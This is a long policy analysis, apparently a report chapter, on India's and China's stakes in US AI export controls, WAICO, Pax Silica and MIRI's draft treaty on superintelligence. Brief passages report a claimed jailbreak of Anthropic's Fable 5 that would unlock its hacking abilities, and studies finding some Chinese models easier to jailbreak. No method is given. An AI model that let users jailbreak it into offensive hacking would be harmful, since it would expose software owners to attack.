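India belongs to the G77 but bargains over AI mostly on its own. Its companies rely on American chips, cloud services and models, and in a year and a half the US government twice changed the terms of foreign access to them. Both decisions left India under limits it did not help write, as a US–China condominium might, although China had no part in either.

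### The diffusion rule, January to May 2025

A week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import. It divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
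| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia, Israel and Poland | About 50,000 H100 equivalents per country for 2025–2027 |
| 3 | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Sudan | Sales effectively forbidden |

The first tier included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. It also excluded Israel, Poland and Switzerland, so the rule favored America's closest allies rather than rich countries in general.

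A ceiling of 50,000 H100s is about 0.3% of the world's current AI computing power, but it was enough to train one very large model. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster would have had about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, and could have finished a run of 10^26 operations, near the largest of early 2025, in two months. But it would have had no chips left for anything else, and would have fallen further behind each year as the leaders' runs grew.

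Under the rule, a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its chip ceiling, and American cloud companies could build data centres in Tier 2 countries under separate allowances. India could therefore have hosted more chips, but American firms would have owned many of them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of the most capable closed models, but it did not stop foreigners from using those models over the internet.

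The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so the ceilings never applied. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, therefore goes too far when it says that India's place in Tier 2 capped its chip imports and obstructed its training of large models. But the ceiling would have mattered later. In February 2026 India set a target of 100,000 publicly backed AI chips by the end of the year, which would be twice the ceiling if they were all as powerful as an H100.

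The Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would negotiate with countries one at a time. By the spring of 2026 it had not settled on a replacement, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes the change as a move from rules to "ad hoc horse-trading". India no longer faced a fixed limit but did not know what limit might follow. The Takshashila paper calls this volatility a strategic risk in itself, because access now depends on "the policy mood of the US administration".

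The three tiers resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state, but one American administration issued this rule and the next dropped it within four months. A treaty with China would be much harder to undo. Washington could not relax its terms for India alone if Beijing had a right to object.

### India at the UN and in New Delhi

India told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that governments should avoid stigmatising technologies and that "access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted" (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). George, who spoke for the Indian foreign ministry, added that governments should settle questions of arms control "in an inclusive and transparent manner within the appropriate forums".

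The sentence about access would apply to a treaty that relied on controlling chips. The sentence about forums concerned military uses of AI, so it would apply to a limit on civilian models only if India regarded the limit as arms control. That is quite possible, since the argument for a limit would be that the models are dangerous.

India's domestic AI guidelines aim to ensure that AI "is not concentrated in a handful of firms or geographies". Xavier, in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, sees this as reflecting a deeper fear in New Delhi that others are using new technologies to freeze the present order and deny rising powers room to grow. This amounts to the lock-in charge, though the wording is Xavier's and not the government's.

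In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces how the summits' focus changed. The Bletchley declaration referred to AI safety 15 times, the Seoul declaration 14 times and the Paris declaration 6 times. The New Delhi declaration did not refer to it at all, and dealt instead with "secure and trusted" AI and with spreading AI's benefits.

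India's summit won the widest support of any in the series. Ninety-two countries endorsed its declaration, including China, Russia and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier. Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India conclude that a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. The attendance and agenda support that conclusion, but the declaration is voluntary and commits its signatories to little. Leaving out the word "safety" probably also helped win US support, since the US vice-president had told the Paris summit to pay more attention to AI's opportunities.

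India obtained two other voluntary texts. Twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to computing power, data and models. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to test their models in more languages and publish findings on how people use them. Neither text covered continued supply, which soon mattered more to Indian customers.

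A US–China treaty would probably start with the risks that India had steered the summits away from. India has not dropped the subject altogether, and a working group at the summit proposed a shared repository for safety testing in the Global South. But Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, as saying in June 2026 that it was "still time for innovation" and too early to regulate. He added that India would not hesitate to regulate when the time came. India might therefore oppose an early cap on training even if it had helped to draft it.

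### Joining Pax Silica

On the summit's last day, India signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement among "trusted partners" on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The first signatories had met in December 2025 without India. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) notes that critics had already called the group a club whose members could control the chokepoints of the chip industry.

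India joined because it hoped for better access. Under the diffusion rule it would have needed a licence for advanced chips, whereas the declaration refers to giving trusted partners "the full stack" of AI technology. Washington had attached no licensing conditions by March 2026. ISAS called this an upgrade in India's standing. Bhandari was more cautious because the members had not worked out the details, and advised the State Department to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology that India adopted. The Takshashila paper similarly argues that joining the group does not guarantee any number of chips at any price.

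### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has stronger hacking abilities, mostly to vetted organisations. These organisations use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

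The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past the safeguards that keep users from its hacking abilities. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence that contradicted its account.

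Critics in America said the order was too broad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calling it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using American models. Britain had been in the first tier of the diffusion rule, but in June its citizens had no better access than India's.

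The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, set out the terms (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the ban if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

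American companies owe all of these duties to the American government. Foreign customers were not parties to the terms and gained no right to notice, an explanation or an appeal.

### What Indian users lost

India accounts for 5.8% of the use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, second only to the United States, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. Indian users lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release and did not get it back until July. The direct damage was modest because most of them could keep working with Anthropic's older models.

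It is less clear what India lost with Mythos. Chowdhury (2026), in *Mythos Blocked*, an Economic Times podcast, says India had only just gained access through Project Glasswing when the order cut it off. But The Wire reports that this access was to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had not named India when it announced it was adding about 150 organisations. The order did not cover Mythos Preview. In early July, Krishnan was still describing India as one of the trusted countries that hoped to take part. India therefore probably lost an expected place in the programme rather than a service it was already using.

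A place in the programme mattered to the government because it wanted to test the software behind its banks and telephone networks before attackers did. After 1 July, Mythos 5 remained open only to the programme's original participants, so Indians still had no access after the ban formally ended. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta 2026) reports that the IT ministry had begun testing critical code with other models, which Krishnan estimated had 60–70% of Mythos's ability. The ministry also sped up its work on Indian frontier models.

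Gupta describes Indian firms evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models that Washington could not switch off. Experts told Gupta that firms that switched to them would be slow to switch back, because they would have to repeat their testing, staff training and regulatory certification. The Trump administration had justified its tough line on advanced models partly by the danger of misuse in China, but the order gave Indian companies a reason to adopt Chinese models.

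### Officials asked for reliability

Krishnan was in Washington for a meeting of the Pax Silica countries while the order was in force. The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* quotes him complaining that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs." Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, answered that Washington wanted a "gradual, measured approach" that would keep both countries safe, and that the rest was too sensitive to discuss in public.

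Krishnan said the Americans had given an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Five days later, Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to cut off access. The two positions are consistent if the assurance covered only trusted partners, or only technology that Washington had formally approved for India, but nobody published its wording. Krishnan did not rely entirely on the assurance, and said India needed at least three or four trusted suppliers for a range of technologies.

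The order also strengthened an existing campaign for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under Indian control. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, less than 1% of what the five largest American spenders on AI were investing annually. Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, wanted India to concentrate on building applications rather than trying to compete with such spending.

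Two of Gupta's interviewees asked for a better place in the American system. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer, said that India should demand "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent scheme for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, also wanted published tiers, arguing that case-by-case approval would turn access into leverage in negotiations. Their proposals come close to reviving the diffusion rule with India in the first tier.

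### The nuclear comparison

In remarks quoted by Indian newspapers, Krishnan compared the cut-off to the pandemic, which had taught countries not to depend on one supplier. Commentators made the comparison with nuclear technology. In the Economic Times on 22 June, Kapoor and Zutshi wrote that India had faced such denial before and had responded by building its own nuclear programme over decades. They then qualified the comparison, arguing that nuclear technology depends on physical facilities and reaches fixed thresholds, while AI keeps changing and will spread whatever India does.

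The Takshashila paper, written before the order, rejects the comparison more firmly. It argues that treating AI like a nuclear weapon leads governments to think they must develop it first and then deny it to others, even though rivals will soon catch up. It says India would do better to see AI as a general-purpose technology. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, did compare the strongest models to nuclear weapons on the day the order ended.

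The differences between the two episodes support those who doubt the comparison. India's 1974 nuclear test provoked restrictions that lasted more than thirty years. India had done nothing to provoke the June 2026 order, which applied equally to every foreign country and lasted less than three weeks. But commentators were right that the exporter decided alone in both cases, and that India's contracts and good standing did not protect it.

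Officials may also have had practical reasons to avoid the comparison. Krishnan was asking Washington to treat India as a trusted partner, and a reminder of India's 1974 nuclear test would not have helped his case.

### Indian comment on the autumn summits

The Trump–Xi meetings of September and November revived talk in India of a "G2", a world run by the two largest powers. Xavier had already written that a grand bargain between the two countries on data, chip supply chains and digital infrastructure would be "New Delhi's worst nightmare". The term "G2" has spread partly because Trump uses it. K.C. Singh recalls in his column *US-China Thaw: India Frozen Out* (2026) that Trump described the May summit in Beijing as a G2 encounter.

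Most of this commentary concerns India's general standing rather than AI. Tomar, in *Trump–Xi Thaw And What It Will Mean For India And America Ties*, warns that American priorities may no longer automatically match India's. Hindustan Times' *Unwise to ignore what Xi's US visit pageantry masked* (2026) argues that the ceremony in Washington hid an important strategic shift, although the US and China continue to compete. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, veteran American diplomats played down the danger of major concessions to China or Russia, according to Hindustan Times' *India watches as Trump, Putin and Xi sit down for landmark trilateral* (2026).

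The political scientist Amitabh Mattoo discusses a condominium by name in *The G2 illusion* (Business Standard, 2026) and thinks it very unlikely. To run Asia together, the two powers would need similar goals, agreed spheres of influence and other countries willing to follow them, and Mattoo finds none of these. China wants to change the order in Asia that the United States wants to preserve, and Japan, India, Indonesia and Vietnam have interests of their own.

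Mattoo worries more about small deals between Washington and Beijing that are each defensible but gradually erode the interests of America's partners. The AI arrangements of September 2026 fit this description better than that of a condominium. Few people could object to a channel for reporting AI incidents. But if the two governments added agreed definitions, then shared tests, then limits on what either would export, India might find most of the rules in place before anyone had proposed a treaty.

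Mattoo's doubts about a joint order in Asia apply less well to AI. Washington and Beijing could disagree over Taiwan and still want to keep dangerous models from spreading, just as the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War. But Mattoo's third condition, that others must be willing to follow, still applies to any treaty that Washington and Beijing want the rest of the world to join.

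India could also lose access without any agreement between the US and China. *India Must Build AI Choice, Not AI Dependence*, published in India's World, describes the country as "caught between two powers" that were both considering tighter export controls on chips and models. Some Indians have reason to prefer the rivalry. The Takshashila paper argues that a supplier with no competitor has little reason to offer good terms, and that India benefits from Chinese open models even though it will not buy Chinese chips for its AI infrastructure. A US–China pact against releasing the strongest open models would take away that benefit.

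### Objecting to the club, or to being outside it

India's public statements support the view that it objects to two-power rule on principle. It told the Security Council that access must not be restricted and that arms control belongs in inclusive forums. Its guidelines warn against concentration in a few countries, and it used its summit to put developing countries' concerns first.

India's conduct fits the other reading better. It joined an American group that reserves the best access for trusted partners in the same week that it collected signatures for the democratic diffusion of AI. In June Krishnan sought reliable supply for India and for that group. India had accepted a similar exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008. Xavier adds that India has often taken part reluctantly in UN efforts to govern technology and prefers small coalitions it can help found.

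This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. A ministry that needs to protect its banks will ask for access immediately, whatever it thinks about who should make the rules, and no country could have negotiated a better system for everyone during an 18-day ban. India has also never had to choose between a place for itself in an AI treaty and a fairer treaty for others. Its record on nuclear trade suggests that it would take the place, but that is one case, and a government that wants to lead the Global South would do itself more political harm by taking it now.

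Krishnan put the most emphasis on dependence on a single supplier, which neither reading captures. Helping to draft a treaty or having a vote at the UN would not end that dependence. India would need something closer to a guarantee of supply that Washington could not revoke by letter, and freedom to keep using open-weight models from China and elsewhere. The Takshashila paper advises India to stay out of any coalition that would restrict the release of open models, so a treaty that did so might lose India's support even if it offered India a role in drafting it.

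A cap on training would have done India little harm at the start of 2026. Its most ambitious domestically trained model, released by Sarvam AI in March, has 105 billion parameters and is smaller in scale than frontier models. The Takshashila paper described full self-sufficiency as neither achievable nor desirable. Since the June order, the government has been trying to develop Indian frontier models faster, and a low cap would now restrict a programme that Washington gave India a reason to accelerate.

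## China as co-drafter and as a voice for developing countries

China would draft a US–China treaty with the United States, while India would be outside it. Yet China also presents itself as the advocate of developing countries. At the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, Xi Jinping said that AI must not be a game for rich countries and rich people. China issues joint statements with the G77 and led the 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), ambassador Jia Guide told the Geneva dialogue in July that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that countries had a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides".

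China also has its own grievance, because American export controls keep it from getting the best chips. When Chinese diplomats complain about denied technology, they are describing China's situation as well as Kenya's. But Washington could settle that complaint for China alone. If it relaxed its chip controls on China in exchange for a joint training cap, Beijing would get much of what it wanted, while other countries would have no better access to chips and would also face a cap.

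### China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China has already denounced one two-power treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and later joined it. It rejected the 1963 test-ban treaty, and when it exploded its first bomb in 1964, it said it was breaking the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. In June 1968 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT a "nuclear fraud" that the United States and the Soviet Union had hatched.

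The treaty did China little harm, because China's 1964 test made it a recognised nuclear-weapon state whether it signed or not. Staying out also left it free to help Pakistan build the bomb.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. More than 140 states were already members, and France had announced the previous year that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside. China has since insisted on treaty membership as a condition for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has kept India out. China's path looks like the one Shampa Biswas described for India, from attacking the nuclear club to enjoying membership in it, except that China never needed an exemption.

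Chinese state media still use the old argument. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.org.cn, says that powerful countries often used non-proliferation as a pretext for restricting access, creating a permanent division between haves and have-nots. It compares Western export controls on AI to this practice but does not mention that China is one of the nuclear haves. The commentary does not commit the government, but Chinese officials would find it awkward to defend a treaty open to the same criticism.

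### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based, with the UN Secretary-General in attendance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa are among the founders.

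Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November Xinhua counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, though India has not joined.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation's purposes are to make "human-centric" AI available to all, create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the AI divide and deal with AI's risks collectively. It may work only on civilian AI. It is to act mostly as a broker and standards forum, matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, supporting capacity-building and open-source software, and aligning national strategies, rules and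 technical standards.

None of these functions would let WAICO limit a model, inspect a data centre or stop an export. As it stands, it could not enforce a US–China treaty or guarantee a member's supply of chips or models.

Formally, the members are equal. Every member state sits on a council that decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 could decide. (Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with the original 29 members, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.) These rules are more generous than the NPT's, since no member has a veto.

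China's influence would come from hosting the headquarters, having started the project, and being able to offer more money and technology than any other member. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals may also give money if the council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese AI firms could therefore help fund the body that aligns other countries' technical standards.

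The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras worries that it might then have so few members that it would be bilateral in all but name. China's legislature approved ratification in a decision dated 6 November, making China the first to ratify. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was still talking about setting up the organisation, so the agreement had probably not come into force.

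Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to make its approach, with strong state control of information, seem normal. It could do this by training officials and setting standards, even if WAICO never replaced another forum. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. She thinks it may help China more by giving it a standing group of supporters at the UN than by writing principles.

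Blablová's reading is more relevant to a condominium, because if Beijing agreed on a text with Washington, it could first show the text to 37 other governments in a forum it hosts.

### What China has delivered

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Xi promised at the Shanghai conference that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. He also promised that China would open centres for cooperation on AI applications with regional blocs, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and install its "Mazu" system, which uses AI to give early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

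The training offer provides 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each member of the G77. That might matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not change a country's position in the industry. Asia Times calls delivery the harder test and notes that observers found few public details in the plan China announced in 2025. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which Xi had not offered in any quantity.

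Open-weight models are different because anyone can already download them. *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures of more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen models, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Hugging Face's chief executive put the Chinese share of all open-model downloads at 41%, a much narrower lead.

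Download figures are a poor measure of use in developing countries because they are worldwide totals, and one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot with open weights, two to four times as much as people in other regions. But Chinese models draw few of the visits to the main chatbot sites, so they seem to have spread furthest among developers who run them on their own machines or build them into other products. Price matters most for these uses, and website statistics don't count them.

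Downloadable models such as Qwen are the most valuable thing China has given developing countries, and Alibaba and its competitors released most of them. Countries can use Qwen without joining WAICO, and Beijing cannot cut off a downloaded model as Washington cut off Fable 5 in June. Blablová says such abrupt changes in American policy might make China look like the more predictable partner.

The supply of new models is less secure. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that releasing weights for free leaves Chinese companies with almost no profit, so they may lack the money to keep competing. Reuters has reported that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, citing tension with its national security agenda (The Jerusalem Post carries the story). Nobody has said which models the limits would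 cover, or whether they would stop companies from publishing weights or only from serving foreign customers online. Beijing had not announced a decision at the time of the report, but the report weakens any claim that China opposes restrictions on principle.

Safety may also be a reason. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Chinese officials worried about hackers using these models would have the same motive as the American officials who ordered the June cut-off, and open weights would be an obvious subject for a joint agreement.

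### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 governments

The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, a supply-chain agreement that India joined in February 2026. By August it had about two dozen members, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. Members can join shared AI investment projects, and Washington wants them to coordinate export controls and rely less on US adversaries for minerals, chips and models. In June, 35 governments, including Pax Silica's members, signed a looser "AI Opportunity Statement", which commits them only to a shared vision with the United States.

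| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China | United States |
| Legal form | Treaty, open to any state with the council's approval | Non-binding declaration |
| Countries | 38 signatories by November 2026 | About two dozen by August 2026 |
| Offered to members | Training, cooperation centres, shared standards | Joint investment, the prospect of better access to American technology |
| Asked of members | Annual contributions | Cooperation on supply chains and export controls |

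On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 governments to choose. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They added that signing Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the letter's point was that "you can't have it both ways", though the draft does not name China.

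There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department refused to comment. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the analyst Rui Ma, who warned that the letter could do Washington more harm than good, because the United States would appear to be using supply chains as a weapon while China offered open technology.

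Kazakhstan probably prompted the draft. In June it became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, and in July it signed the WAICO agreement (*Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, The Times of Central Asia, 2026). In Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also offered to host WAICO's regional office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Kazakhstan can risk working with both sides because it has large reserves of the minerals that advanced chips require. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that in mid-September Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups, and that Washington was signalling that this might not be possible for long.

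No other country had joined both, which suggests that most governments were already choosing between them, or waiting, before any letter arrived. Membership in Pax Silica also limits a country's choices less than Washington might like. India is a member, but its companies are testing Chinese open-weight models, and nothing reported from the draft would stop them. Dhanani (2026) adds in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are expanding their own technology offers to developing countries, which gives some governments a way to avoid relying wholly on either power.

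The two coalitions make a condominium look distant. Officials who draft a letter telling countries to stay out of China's organisation are not preparing to write joint rules with China, even though the two governments set up their AI dialogue only a month later. But coalitions can also help spread a joint text. In 1967 Washington and Moscow each had an alliance to consult and persuade, which is roughly how the NPT gained its first supporters.

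### Whether Beijing wants a G2

China may not want to run anything jointly with the United States. Sengupta (2026), in *The G2 that isn't and India's strategic opportunity*, argues that Washington has accepted a G2 world just as Beijing has lost interest in one. He says China wants several centres of power and does not want to share America's burdens. It resisted, for example, when Trump proposed that it join an operation to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Its reluctance may be older than he suggests, since Premier Wen Jiabao in 2009 called the idea of two countries running the world baseless and wrong.

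In September, the two leaders' positions on AI were nearly the opposite of what Sengupta described, since Xi sounded keener on controls than Trump did. But Xi did not ask for rules made by two countries.

A government that rejects a G2 in general can still sign a narrow agreement with its rival. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and few developing countries had reason to object. If the subject were training caps or open models, China would probably negotiate the main terms with Washington and then take the text to the UN as a multilateral proposal. That would formally meet the G77's demand for a UN forum, but its members would have as little to decide as most non-nuclear states had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

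### Acceptance or lost standing

One prediction is that developing countries would be more willing to accept a treaty if China helped draft it, because the G77 would find it hard to condemn its own partner's text. China could also press Washington to include money, training and technology for these countries, which China has separately promised to provide.

The Soviet Union had a similar advantage in 1968, but it did not help much. Moscow gave aid and weapons to many newly independent countries and presented itself as their ally against colonialism. Cuba still voted against the NPT, and Algeria, Mali and Guinea, which all received Soviet aid, abstained. China's position is somewhat better because it negotiates alongside the G77, which the Soviet Union did not do. But China and the G77 have been issuing joint statements on general principles, and they may not stay aligned on a treaty that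 imposes real limits.

The opposite prediction is that China would lose its standing in the Global South by signing. A cap that let Chinese companies keep their strongest models would give China the privilege that its state media attack. It would also conflict with the views of China's guests. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". He thought countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

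The Soviet case is a reason to doubt this prediction too. India had refused to sign the NPT, yet in August 1971 it signed a treaty of friendship with Moscow because it needed a powerful friend against Pakistan and China. Countries that depend on cheap Chinese models would probably be just as practical, at least while China kept supplying them.

Developing countries' reaction to the agreement would therefore depend largely on how it treated open-weight models. If it stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best ones, developers in Africa and Asia would lose the part of China's offer that they already use, and 5,000 training places would do little to make up for that. If it restricted only models far beyond what those developers could run, most of their governments would have little reason to blame Beijing.

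Whether China could both co-draft a treaty and speak for developing countries would also depend on what counts as inclusion. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that inclusion should mean "not seats at the table but capability provision", such as the ability to evaluate models and get computing power. This is a fair point, since many poor countries have signed documents that changed nothing for them. But the standard is convenient for China as a possible co-drafter, because a treaty that it and the United States wrote alone would meet it if it came with enough aid. The G77 has asked for both the aid and a part in writing the rules.

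Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as a bloc, and expect countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as the price of computing power. These countries would probably also divide over a joint text. China's help in writing it might reassure Ethiopia or Laos. India would more likely be suspicious of a treaty that favoured China, as it was of the NPT.

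## Whom a published draft treaty on superintelligence would hold back

Private researchers have published draft treaties on AI, though neither Washington nor Beijing has. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, four MIRI researchers published a revised version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) kept the same limits on training but gave control of the treaty to the United States and China.

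Neither text has official standing. The drafters call their numbers guesses, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. But the revised version is probably the closest published text to a treaty for a US–China condominium, and its articles are precise enough to show who would lose what.

### What members could train

Both versions of the draft treaty set limits based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. No member could allow a training run above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run in advance, submit its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Below 10^22, nobody would need permission.

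Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A university with a small cluster could therefore train small models freely. But a cluster of 50,000 H100s, India's allowance under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, would reach the 10^24 ceiling in under six hours at the same rate per chip. MIRI's cap is much tighter than that rule, but it would also bind American companies.

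The cap is also below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI set it low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because developers get more capability from the same compute every year.

Scher and colleagues would exempt existing models from the cap, so people could go on using the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Companies have published the weights of many of these models, so nobody could recall those anyway. Each further training run on an existing model could use no more than 10^23 operations. Owners of closed models would not have to share them, because the article on safety testing gives members access to a model they did not train only if its owner agrees.

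### Chips, research and inspectors

A cap on training would do little if countries could hide their chips, so each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared building and register its location and, where possible, its serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips, and owners would have to switch off any that inspectors could not check. American and Chinese data centres would face the same duties as those elsewhere, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not require the five nuclear powers to admit inspectors.

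Scher and colleagues expect that owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger monitored data centre and connect remotely. A poorer country with several university clusters and no large data centre might have to build one.

Both versions would also restrict research, because better methods would let developers get round a limit on compute. The If Anyone Builds It draft covers any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier-type AI, training methods suited to consumer hardware, and better AI chips. Researchers with little money have the most reason to work on the first two. The later version covers only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification, and it encourages applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

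Both versions restrict advances in making and designing AI chips. A country trying to start a chip industry would need approval to buy the machinery from another member, and in the later version both the United States and China would have to agree. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could build factories as a member and then leave. The fear is reasonable, but the rule would also protect the firms that already lead the industry.

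### Who would run it

The two versions differ most over who makes the decisions.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may add others |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus, so either can veto |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approved if the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
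| Exceptions to the cap | Two-thirds of the council | The technical staff, unless a council member vetoes |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendments | Fail if any member objects | Take effect when the council agrees |
| Who pays | All members | Council members |

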